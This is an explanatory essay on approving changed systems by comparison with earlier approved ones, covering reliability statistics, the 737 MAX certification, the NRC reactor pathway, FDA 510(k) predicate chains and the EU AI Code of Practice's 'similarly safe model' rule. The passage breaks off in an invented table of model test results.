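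Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using everything known about the old system's failure probability as the prior for the new system, then updating it with the new test results. This gives an optimistic estimate, though it seems cautious when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's average failure probability is about 0.001 and the new system passes 100,000 tests. The method gives a failure probability of about 9 in a million, but the worst case compatible with the same beliefs is 26 in a million. The estimates differ because a new system that is no worse could still be only slightly better than a poor old one, and just good enough to pass the tests.

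Most of this depends on $c$, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had quantified it. For a repaired program, they suggest looking at how often similar repairs have made things worse. Adding an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system could justify a high $c$, but not certainty, because the monitor may have design faults of its own. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that there was no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. The calculation shows what a judgement of similarity is worth, but somebody still has to make that judgement for each hazard.

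The same mathematics applies if the system stays the same but its surroundings change. In that case $c$ is the confidence that the new surroundings are no more demanding than the old ones. The reasoning about Ariane 5 went wrong on this point.

### Later results on old and new evidence

Salako and colleagues applied the method to a self-driving car that has driven safely in one city and is about to start in another. The target is fewer than one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 300 million miles without a fatal accident, according to the $3/T$ formula. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than the target needs about 75 million miles, even without a record from the first city.

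A record from the first city can reduce the mileage required in the second, in some cases to zero. But if the record keeps growing, the required mileage eventually rises again, without limit. A very long record suggests that the car is almost perfect in the first city, which makes it harder to show that the car is no worse in the second. The assessor's stated beliefs don't exclude a car that is superb in one city and mediocre in the other, so the worst-case calculation focuses on that possibility. An assessor who finds it implausible has to explain why and add that belief to the calculation.

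In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) estimated how much new evidence old evidence can replace. Their example is a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult situations make up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones, or roughly one for every eight. With 200 summer scenarios, adding the thousand winter ones raises confidence from 84% to 90% that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 scenarios, but further winter driving adds little. These figures depend on beliefs invented for the example. The example also assumes that the car itself doesn't change, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

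Caution of this kind requires a lot of evidence. In their 2025 paper, Salako and Muhammad asked how many failure-free demands would justify 99% confidence that the next 46 would also succeed. An assessor who initially treated every failure probability as equally likely would need 4,602. If those beliefs were only partially specified, the worst-case method required 46,861. After one failure, the totals rose to 9,229 and 52,320. If the assessor's initial beliefs are too vague, no number of later successes can make up for a single failure. A regulator may find such results too pessimistic to act on, but they show how much of a more optimistic claim comes from assumptions rather than evidence.

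### Near misses as evidence about rare accidents

One might object that operating records are useless for the accidents that matter most. Two railways may both have gone thirty years without a major collision although one of them is ten times as dangerous. The usual reply is that accidents have precursors, such as a signal passed at danger or a barrier that stays up, and these are common enough to count. The rate of accidents that begin with a given precursor is

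$$\lambda_{\text{accident}} = \lambda_{\text{precursor}} \times P(\text{accident} \mid \text{precursor})$$

Suppose 1,000 level crossings have operated for ten years, or 87.6 million hours in total, without a collision. The $3/T$ formula gives a bound of $3.4 \times 10^{-8}$ collisions per hour. Suppose the barriers also stayed up 20 times as a train approached. With 95% confidence, the rate of such failures is below $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. If traffic counts show that a car would be in the way in at most one in 100 of these failures, the rate of collisions from this cause is below $3.3 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour, about a tenth of the first bound.

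The improvement comes entirely from the traffic counts. Twenty near misses without a collision show only that the chance of a near miss becoming a collision is probably below 14%. Multiplying by 14% instead of 1% gives $4.6 \times 10^{-8}$, which is no better than ignoring the near misses. To learn about accidents from near misses, engineers need separate knowledge of how near misses lead to accidents.

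Near misses are more useful for comparing two systems. If a new type of crossing has 40 barrier failures in the same number of hours as the old type's 20, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the railway finds out long before anyone is hurt. The comparison works only if a barrier failure is equally dangerous at both types of crossing, which it wouldn't be if trains ran much faster at one of them. It also requires equally thorough reporting, since a railway that encourages staff to report near misses will seem to have more of them.

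Some accidents have no recorded precursors. A log of barrier failures doesn't include drivers who weave around lowered barriers, although a camera could record them. A software fault that only one unusual input can trigger may give no warning, however carefully the operator monitors the old system.

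## Approvals that build on earlier approvals in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices

Operating records build up slowly, so many regulators also rely on earlier approvals. An aviation regulator mostly reviews what a manufacturer has changed in an approved design. The US medical device regulator compares each new product with one already on the market, which may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older one. Reviewing only the changes can miss their effects on unchanged parts. Comparing each product with its predecessor can let many small losses of safety add up to a large one.

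### Which requirements a modified aircraft must meet

An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate, the regulator's approval of a design. If it later modifies the design, it can apply for an amended certificate instead of a new one. Boeing has done this repeatedly with the 737, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 1967. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) responded to a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes.

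Safety requirements get stricter over the decades. If a modified aircraft only had to meet the requirements that applied to the original, manufacturers could still build new aeroplanes to 1960s standards, but they would put off useful improvements if every modification meant bringing the whole aircraft up to date. The changed product rule, section 21.101 of the US aviation regulations, is a compromise that works in three steps.

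1. The FAA decides whether the design needs a new type certificate. According to the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, it does if the change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly everything again.

2. If an amended certificate is enough, the manufacturer must show that the change and the "areas affected by the change" meet the requirements in force on the date of its application, as the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* sets out.

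3. The manufacturer can use an earlier version of a requirement in some cases. The FAA may find that the change isn't significant, that it doesn't affect the area in question, or that the latest version would be impractical or add little to safety.

A change counts as significant if it alters the general configuration or the principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. The FAA must consider the change together with earlier relevant changes, much as rail's additionality criterion requires.

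If a manufacturer fits heavier engines to a certified aeroplane, the engine mountings are clearly an affected area and the cabin doors are clearly not. The flight controls are harder to classify. The manufacturer hasn't replaced any part of them, but the heavier engines change how the aeroplane responds to them. The flight controls will get a fresh review only if somebody notices this.

The rule originally required the manufacturer to show that the "changed product" complied. In 2012, the FAA amended the rule to narrow this requirement to the change and the areas it affects. The FAA explained in 2013 that it had always intended applicants to evaluate a change and its effects, not to recertify the whole product, and that the new wording matched existing practice. The amendment therefore probably had little effect, but it shows how much the evaluation depends on identifying the affected areas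 correctly.

### The 737 MAX and a function meant to preserve similarity

The Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. This affected how the aeroplane handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), its purpose was to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

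MCAS was originally designed to operate only at high speed, when the aeroplane had both a high angle of attack and a high acceleration, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also removed the acceleration condition, so a false reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate MCAS.

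Earlier 737s had similar sensors. A false reading could trigger a stall warning, which is distracting but doesn't move the aeroplane's nose. On the MAX, the same reading could cause MCAS to push the nose down, and if the pilots corrected this with the trim switches on the control column, MCAS could start again five seconds later. Reviewers who concentrated on new parts could easily miss that the consequences of a sensor failure had become far worse, because the sensor itself had hardly changed.

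Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and follow an existing procedure. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the sensor failure that would cause this movement. The pilots in the tests therefore didn't face the stall warning and the disagreeing speed and altitude readings that the failure would also cause. The crews of both 737 MAX flights that crashed had to deal with all of these at once.

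#### What the investigators concluded

The FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to examine the 737 MAX's certification. In its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel found that the documents submitted to the FAA had not evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" (Shepardson and Freed, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, 2019). *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (Polek, 2019) adds that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. According to the German broadcaster DW, the panel also found that Boeing had altered MCAS during certification and communicated important changes poorly.

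The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the process under the changed product rule had not adequately addressed cumulative effects, the integration of systems, or human factors. It recommended evaluating every change from the perspective of the whole aircraft, including the flight and maintenance crews. It also recommended criteria for recognising when an old design can no longer support the safety improvements that current rules require.

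The rule had also let Boeing keep an older style of crew alerts. Current requirements specify how an aircraft should present warnings so that pilots can tell which is most urgent, and Boeing obtained an exception from parts of them. The safety assessment had relied on the crew's ability to sort out several alerts at once.

Official reports disagreed about how far the amended certificate was to blame. A special committee appointed by the US Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that certifying the MAX as a new type would not have made it safer. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, concluded that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed because an aircraft model that complied with the regulations had still crashed twice in five months.

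The special committee has a point, because a manufacturer can also make mistaken assumptions about pilots in a completely new aircraft. But a new certificate would have required modern crew alerts and removed the incentive to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors so that airlines could save on training. The panel's remedy seems better targeted than requiring new certificates in general, since a manufacturer can trace the effects of a change through the whole aircraft without reanalysing every unrelated part.

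#### What the reforms altered

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the controls without a command from the pilot. For significant changes to large aeroplanes, it called for safety assessments that consider effects on the whole aeroplane and realistic pilot response times. It also required the FAA to work with other authorities on revising the changed product rule, so that regulators evaluate how changes affect the whole aircraft.

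In August 2024, the FAA issued a rule that makes system safety assessments more consistent across different systems, with particular emphasis on combinations in which one failure stays hidden until another occurs. Exceptions in the changed product rule may still let a modified aircraft meet earlier requirements in some areas, so derivatives won't necessarily have to meet the new rule in full.

The changed product rule itself has been revised less. In August 2026, the eCFR text still required compliance for "the change and areas affected by the change", the wording introduced in 2012.

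Congress also set a deadline of December 2022, after which the FAA could no longer certify a large aeroplane without modern crew alerts. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss it. Boeing and its supporters argued that having different alerts on different versions might dangerously confuse pilots who switched between them. Just before the deadline, Congress exempted both versions but required additional safety features, including an improved way of checking the angle of attack. Similarity between aircraft does have safety benefits for pilots who fly more than one, but the same argument can be made for every later version, so an outdated feature can remain indefinitely.

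### Reactor designs that another department has already tested

In aviation, the FAA builds on its own earlier approvals. The NRC, which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, now has a procedure for building on approvals granted by other organizations.

The Department of Energy and the Department of Defense can authorise certain reactors for research or military use. On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to create a faster approval pathway for designs that either department has tested and that have been shown to function safely. The NRC is to review only risks that may arise from the new commercial use, and not revisit those the departments have already addressed.

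The NRC and the Department of Energy soon put this into an agreement. Under an addendum signed that October, NRC reviews would focus on new risks, such as those from later design changes (Camacho, 2025, *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing*). Guidance also lets NRC staff take part earlier, by observing Department of Energy and Pentagon reviews, asking questions and submitting comments (E&E News, *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews*).

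#### The rule as it stands

The NRC already required applicants with innovative designs to show that the safety features work. They could either test a prototype over a sufficient range of normal and accident conditions, or use analysis, tests or experience to show that each feature works and that the features don't interfere with one another.

The NRC's final rule lets an applicant use an earlier authorisation by either department to show the same thing. The applicant must explain how aspects of that authorisation satisfy NRC regulations. It must also address any changes in the design, its functions, the hazards, the site or the safety assumptions, and show that the changed reactor still meets NRC requirements. According to *Up & Atom*, a blog by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the NRC published the rule on 26 October 2026 and it took effect on 25 November.

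In an invented example of how the rule could divide the work, the Department of Energy tests a 10 MW (thermal) reactor in a desert, and a company then wants to build a 30 MW version beside a river, near a town. Immediately after shutdown, a reactor still produces heat equal to about 6.5% of its full power, so the cooling system has to remove about 0.65 MW in the test reactor and 1.95 MW in the commercial one.

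| Subject | What the tests showed | What remains for the NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel at normal temperatures | No damage | Whether the commercial fuel and temperatures are the same |
| Cooling after shutdown | The system removed up to 1 MW | Whether it can remove 1.95 MW |
| Flooding | Nothing, because the desert site can't flood | The full analysis |
| Evacuating people nearby | Nothing, because nobody lived nearby | The full analysis |

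The cooling system may be too weak for the commercial reactor even if it passed every test, just as the copied level crossing gave too little warning on the faster line.

The NRC has also published guidance to help applicants plan for this. Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026) describes the guidance, in effect since 23 November, as a voluntary roadmap to selected requirements, meant to increase the overlap between what the departments review and what the NRC needs. Beveridge & Diamond's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance* says the draft covered ten subjects but didn't prescribe exactly how NRC staff should use the earlier analyses.

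#### Arguments for and against the pathway

Supporters mainly want to avoid paying for the same analysis twice. In an NRC press release, Jeremy Bowen, who heads the agency's office for advanced reactors, said of the departments' testing that "we're going to build on that work, not repeat it". When it proposed the rule, the NRC (2026) expected savings for applicants and for itself but couldn't usefully estimate their size. The savings depend on how much of the earlier work applies and how many applicants use it.

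The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that favours new reactors, supported the proposal with conditions. In its *Public Comment on NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized* (2026), it asked the NRC to state that an earlier authorisation may inform its safety decision but not replace it. It also wanted applicants to match the earlier work to NRC requirements and identify gaps and differences in assumptions. It repeated NRC staff's warning that the Department of Energy's pilot projects may not fully cover decommissioning or the whole life of a plant.

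Beyond Nuclear (2026), an anti-nuclear group, and twelve other organisations opposed the proposal. They objected that it didn't define when a design had functioned "safely", whereas US law requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety. They also argued that the NRC would be accepting other agencies' findings without verifying them. Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation in 1974, and in their view the pathway lets the Department of Energy's interest in promoting reactors influence licensing again. They pointed out that the NRC had licensed earlier demonstration projects itself, and had issued construction permits for one pair of test reactors in less than 18 months.

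The objection about the word "safely" concerns whether $R_{\text{old}} \le R_{\text{max}}$, in the notation of the first section. Even a perfect copy of the test reactor isn't acceptable unless the test reactor met the NRC's own limit. A department that authorises a reactor in a desert may reasonably accept a risk that would be too high beside a town. European rail law avoids this problem by recognising an earlier assessment only if it used equivalent criteria.

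The final rule answers some of the criticism. The NRC's announcement, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026), says the agency received 136 comment submissions and clarified that applicants remain responsible for meeting all legal requirements. It also says the NRC will independently evaluate the safety of each commercial project. But the NRC said in its proposal that it didn't expect to repeat technical reviews with the same scope. It can still judge whether an earlier analysis is relevant and good enough, but it is less likely to find a mistake in one it accepts.

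A short test also can't reveal much about rare accidents. One company in the Department of Energy's programme announced its project in December 2025 and planned to start a chain reaction by July 2026, according to Beyond Nuclear. Even a full year of running without a dangerous failure would give an upper bound of three such failures a year, by the formula in the previous section. The tests are useful mainly for checking whether the physics and the safety features behave as the designers predicted. Showing that accidents are rare enough still requires analysis, so it matters a great deal who checks it.

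### How US law compares medical devices

In aviation and nuclear power, someone assessed the original design in full, but that is not always true of medical devices in the United States.

Most new devices of moderate risk reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k), after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer argues that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it cleared 3,173 devices this way in 2017, or 82% of the devices it cleared or approved that year. The riskiest devices normally need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually including clinical trials.

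The FDA decides on substantial equivalence in four steps.

1. It checks that the predicate is legally marketed.
2. It compares the intended uses, which must be the same.
3. It compares the technology, such as the materials, design and source of energy. If the technology is the same, the device is substantially equivalent.
4. If the technology differs, the FDA asks whether the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If they do, the comparison fails. If they don't, the manufacturer must supply data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests are often enough.

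If a new thermometer has a different plastic casing, a standard test can answer familiar questions, such as whether the casing irritates the skin. An ordinary thermometer couldn't serve as the predicate for one that estimated temperature from a person's voice, because that design would raise new questions.

A predicate only has to be legally on the market, whereas a rail reference system must be proven in use and still qualify for approval. When Congress created the procedure in 1976, it let devices already on sale stay on sale, and manufacturers could use them as predicates even though the FDA had never systematically assessed most of them. A device cleared by comparison can become a predicate for the next one. Manufacturers can therefore show that $R_{\text{new}} \le R_{\text{old}}$ at every step without anyone having shown that $R_{\text{old}} \le R_{\text{max}}$.

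The Institute of Medicine, an American scientific advisory body, made this criticism in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review the FDA had requested. Its committee concluded that 510(k) generally doesn't evaluate safety and effectiveness, and can't be made to do so as long as the standard is equivalence to any previously cleared device. It recommended replacing 510(k) with a new system that would use more evidence from devices in service. The committee considered the available information too poor to judge how well 510(k) had protected patients, and it did not conclude that the devices on the market were unsafe.

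#### The ancestry of a metal hip

The ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy, reached the US market through 510(k) without a clinical trial. It had a large metal ball that moved against a metal cup, and wear between them released metal particles that could damage the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled the hip worldwide in August 2010, after British data showed that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years.

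In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) reconstructed the family tree of DePuy's implant. They started with the predicates named in DePuy's submission, looked up the predicates of those devices, and continued in the same way. The tree contained 95 devices and went back more than five decades. It included 52 versions of the cup side of the joint and 15 femoral heads and sleeves. Surgeons had already stopped using some of the older metal-on-metal hips because too many failed.

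A manufacturer can also cite several predicates, each of which may have several of its own. Suppose one hip has a large metal ball that moves against plastic, while another has a small metal ball that moves against metal. A third hip with a large metal ball and a metal cup resembles both, but neither provides evidence of how a large metal ball wears against metal. The new hip combines familiar features in a way that no patient has tried. The assessment of MCAS had the same kind of gap, because the danger lay in how the parts worked together.

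Heneghan and colleagues (2017) found another long lineage among vaginal mesh devices, which surgeons used to treat prolapse and which injured many women. The clearances of 61 devices ultimately went back to six products from between 1985 and 1996.

#### Do recalled predicates lead to more recalls?

Individual cases can't show how common the problem is, so Kadakia and colleagues (2023) examined 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. This is the most serious kind of recall, for defects that could reasonably be expected to cause serious injury or death. They could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of these (44%) had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. They compared the recalled devices with similar ones that had not been recalled and reported that having a recalled predicate was associated with 6.4 times the risk of a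 Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). In the same issue of *JAMA*, Everhart and colleagues also linked problems with predicates to later recalls.

These results are hard to explain as chance, but they don't prove that the choice of predicate caused the later recalls. A new device may inherit a design fault from its predicate. But both devices may also come from the same manufacturer with poor quality control, in which case a different predicate would have made no difference. Some firms may also be quicker to recall products. Whatever the cause, a recalled predicate is a useful warning sign for a regulator deciding which submissions to examine more closely.

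Serious recalls are also rare compared with clearances. At about 3,000 clearances a year, 156 recalled devices in five years is roughly one for every hundred newly cleared. An earlier study by Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) found that 80 of the 113 devices with high-risk recalls from 2005 to 2009, or 71%, had come through 510(k), and it is often cited against the process. That share means little by itself, since most devices come through 510(k). It is more troubling that devices the law treats as lower-risk made up so much of the total.

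#### How the FDA responded

The FDA rejected the Institute of Medicine's main recommendation within hours. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of its device centre, said the agency shouldn't eliminate 510(k) but was open to improving it. The FDA has since made several smaller changes.

In guidance from 2014, the FDA told manufacturers not to use one predicate for the intended use and a different one for the technology. A manufacturer can still cite several predicates, but it can't combine parts of them into an imaginary device. In 2016 the FDA began to require premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips, so a manufacturer could no longer bring one to market by comparing it with an earlier device.

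The FDA published draft guidance on choosing predicates in September 2023. It recommends looking for a predicate that:

- the FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods;
- continues to perform as safely and as well as expected, or better;
- has no unresolved safety problems connected with its design or use;
- has had no recall connected with its design.

Under the draft, manufacturers should also explain their choice of predicate in the public summary of their submission. These are recommendations. The law excludes a predicate only if the FDA has taken it off the market or a court has found it to be misbranded or adulterated. Manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily, so a recalled device usually remains a legal predicate.

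The FDA has also encouraged manufacturers to choose newer predicates. It said in 2018 that nearly a fifth of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old. A newer predicate is more likely to reflect current technology, but it may come at the end of a longer chain of comparisons. Its age is a poor guide to how much it differs from a properly tested device earlier in the chain.

### How small losses add up

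Suppose a regulator accepts a new product if it is at most 5% riskier than its predecessor. US device law doesn't allow such a margin in so many words, but no practical test can show that two products are exactly equally safe, so any comparison tolerates some difference. If each product becomes the reference for the next, and $R_0$ is the risk of the first, the risk after $n$ steps can be as high as

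$$R_n = R_0 \times (1 + 0.05)^n$$

If each system is 5% riskier than the one it is compared with, the risk after twenty steps is $1.05^{20} \approx 2.65$ times the original, although every comparison met the standard. The total depends heavily on the margin allowed at each step.

| Number of steps | 1% worse each time | 5% worse each time | 10% worse each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
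| 5 | 1.05 | 1.28 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.63 | 2.59 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 2.65 | 6.73 |
| 50 | 1.64 | 11.5 | 117 |

These figures are the most the standard permits, not a forecast. Manufacturers also make products safer, and in many industries the improvements have outweighed the losses, but the comparisons don't ensure this. If competition pushes manufacturers towards cheaper materials or faster development, they can use up a little of the margin with each comparison without breaking a rule.

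Nobody is likely to notice a 5% increase in the failure rate from one product to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, engineers would need about 5,000 recorded failures of each product, assuming both see the same amount of use. If the rate rose by 5% at every step, about ten failures of the original and 25 of its twentieth successor would be enough to detect the total increase. Engineers can make that comparison only if somebody has kept the data on the original.

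Small differences between successive devices can add up even when nobody can quantify the risk. Each hip implant in a long series may closely resemble the one before it, while the last differs from the first in material, shape and size. Evidence about the first implant is then of very little use in assessing the last.

### Safeguards against drift

The simplest safeguard is to compare every new product with the same fixed reference. If each may be at most 5% riskier than the original, that limit still holds for the twentieth, which could be 165% riskier if each product were compared only with the one before it. However, the original becomes outdated, and the comparison gets harder as the differences increase.

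A fixed reference can also become too lenient. If each of twenty products is 5% less risky than the last, the risk falls to $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$ of the original. The next product could then be almost three times as risky as its predecessor and still pass a comparison with the original. It therefore makes sense to require comparisons with both the original and the best recent product. French tramway law has a similar effect, since applicants must take account of progress in good engineering practice.

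A regulator can also set performance criteria instead of requiring comparison with an earlier product. Since 2019, the FDA has let manufacturers of some well-understood devices show that these meet its published criteria instead of testing them directly against a predicate. The criteria stay the same however many products pass them. This works only where experts know which measurements matter. For example, a strength criterion for metal hip implants would not have revealed the damage from metal particles.

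Regulators can also limit the total change since the last full assessment. If the limit is a 5% increase in risk and one modification adds 3%, the next may add only 2%. Where risk can't be measured that precisely, the regulator can count or describe the changes instead. The changed product rule does this by considering earlier modifications together with the new one.

Periodic full reviews serve the same purpose, but only if the reviewers judge the product against an absolute standard and can conclude that it is no longer good enough, even though it is almost the same as the one they accepted last time. With a 5% margin and a review after every five steps, the risk can rise by 28% between reviews. If the reviewers then accept the current product as the new starting point, four such rounds can raise the risk to $1.28^4$, or about 2.7 times the original.

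None of these limits would have caught MCAS, because its danger came from a single change rather than an accumulation of changes. Finding such a danger requires someone to trace each change through the whole system and check what now depends on the unchanged parts.

Regulators also need to know which products descend from which. Under British rail guidance, a firm should reassess every system it accepted by comparison if the reference system turns out to be less safe than assumed. In the United States, a device normally keeps its clearance when its predicate is recalled. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg had to reconstruct the hip's chain of predicates from old submissions after patients had been harmed. With a searchable record of predicates, the FDA could trace a recalled device's descendants as soon as the recall began and check which share the fault.

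## The European rule for AI models that resemble an assessed model

The European Union's Code of Practice for AI has its own version of the reference system, in Appendix 2 of its Safety and Security chapter. A developer can compare a new model with a "safe reference model" and, if the comparison succeeds, treat the new one as a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer can then skip some external checks.

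The Code helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, including assessing and reducing systemic risks, roughly the large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing the Code is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

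Developers must always consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. They must also look for others. Each risk is treated like a separate hazard on a railway, so a model can count as similarly safe for cyberattacks but not for manipulation.

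### What can serve as a reference

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Developers send it a Model Report on each model, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. To serve as a reference for a given risk, a model must meet three conditions.

1. Either the model was on the market before the Commission published the chapter on 10 July 2025, or its developer has put it through the Code's full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office its Model Report.
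2. The developer making the comparison has "sufficient visibility" into the reference's design, capabilities, propensities, safety measures and affordances. Affordances are what the surroundings allow a model to do, such as use a web browser.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference's risks are unacceptable.

The first condition lets a model from before July 2025 qualify without a Model Report and without anyone having found its risks acceptable. The drafters presumably wanted a rule that developers could use straight away, when no model had yet been through the new assessment. US device law made the same allowance for its first predicates. The third condition gives some protection, because a developer can't use an old model that it has good reason to think dangerous, but it doesn't require anyone to look for such reasons.

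The second condition is easier to meet with a developer's own models, because under the Code the developer is presumed to know them well enough. This presumption covers another company's model only if the developer has everything it would need for the full assessment, including the parameters. Anyone can download the parameters of some models, but often without a full account of how the models were trained.

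### When a new model counts as similarly safe

The new model must also meet three conditions, again for each systemic risk.

1. After identifying the risks, the developer doesn't reasonably foresee any "materially different" way in which the new model could cause this kind of harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), apart from a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks can be light-weight, but they must be at least state of the art. The developer may disregard a minor increase in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
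3. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safety measures that it could reasonably foresee materially increasing the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

Under the second condition, a high score counts as a sign of danger. That makes sense for a test of how much a model knows about viruses, but not for a test of how well it resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals), where a low score is the worrying result. Propensities and safety measures are therefore left mostly to the third condition, which covers only the differences that the developer knows about.

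The European Commission's text still requires the developer to evaluate the new model's propensities as well as its capabilities, which should reveal many of its differences from the assessed model. It doesn't require the developer to treat anything unchecked as a possible difference, as a cautious engineer would.

The Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement errors or gaps in the developer's knowledge of the reference. This is hard to reconcile with the "negligible margin of error" in the second condition. Suppose the reference answers 40 of 60 biology questions correctly and the new model answers 41. The developer could dismiss the extra answer as measurement error. But the reference may have been lucky and the new model unlucky, so a developer applying the safety margin might want the new model to score 35 or less. The Code gives no figures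 that would settle which approach is right.

A "model" in these comparisons means a single version. A developer that has shown that a version with a content filter is similarly safe needs another comparison for the version without the filter, or for one that can run programs.

### The duties that a developer can skip

The chapter reduces four duties for similarly safe models.

| Duty | What the Code normally requires | What a similarly safe model changes |
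|---|---|---|
| External evaluation (Appendix 3.5) | Qualified independent evaluators test the model before release | The developer can leave them out for each risk where the model is similarly safe |
| Access after release (Measure 3.5) | Enough independent evaluators get free access, including to the version with the fewest safety measures and to any written reasoning | The developer needn't give access for those risks |
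| Regular updates (Measure 7.6) | The AI Office gets a new Model Report at least every six months for the developer's most capable models | The developer needn't send one if the model is similarly safe for every identified risk |
| Publication (Measure 10.2) | The developer publishes summaries of its Model Reports and its general safety framework, as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks | It needn't summarise the Model Report, or the framework if all its models are similarly safe |

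Measure 10.2 doesn't specify whether the model must be similarly safe for every risk or only for one. Measure 7.6 requires it for every risk, and the same reading seems sensible for publication. Otherwise a developer could keep the whole summary private because its model posed a similar hacking risk to an older one, even if the model brought a new biological risk.

The comparison saves outside evaluators much more work than it saves the developer, because everything else in the chapter still applies. The developer must identify the risks, run its own state-of-the-art evaluations, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide before release whether the risks are acceptable. It must also send the AI Office a Model Report, in which it has to justify the choice of reference model, the claim of similarity and the absence of external evaluators.

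It can still save a lot of time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A public call for evaluators can take another 20, so finding and using an external evaluator could add about eight weeks, although some of this can overlap with the developer's own testing. A developer that searches early and finds nobody qualified may also go ahead without external evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

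The chapter also uses a separate comparison to decide whether developers must protect a model's parameters against theft. They normally must, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. This is presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one already available. The exemption does not require anyone to show that the downloadable model is safe.

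Similarity can also create duties. Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss involving one model is a reason to reconsider the Model Reports on similar models, and a reference model and any model compared with it count as similar. If criminals used a small model in a major cyberattack, its developer might have to reopen the assessment of the large model that had served as its reference.

### One large model and two smaller ones

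Siméon Campos, who founded the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, illustrates the rule's purpose in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025). In his example, a developer trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (the names of Anthropic's large, medium and small models) together and plans to release all three. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safety measures, it does most of the work on Opus and has very little left to do specifically for Sonnet and Haiku.

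Even if a developer releases all the models at the same time, Opus becomes a reference only after the developer has completed its assessment of Opus and the AI Office has received the Model Report for it. The Code sometimes lets a developer submit that report up to 15 business days late, with an interim report in the meantime. A developer that used this extra time for Opus probably couldn't yet use it as a reference for the other models.

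Suppose three such models get the following invented results.

| Test | Large model | Medium model | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions answered correctly | 70% | 61% | 48% |
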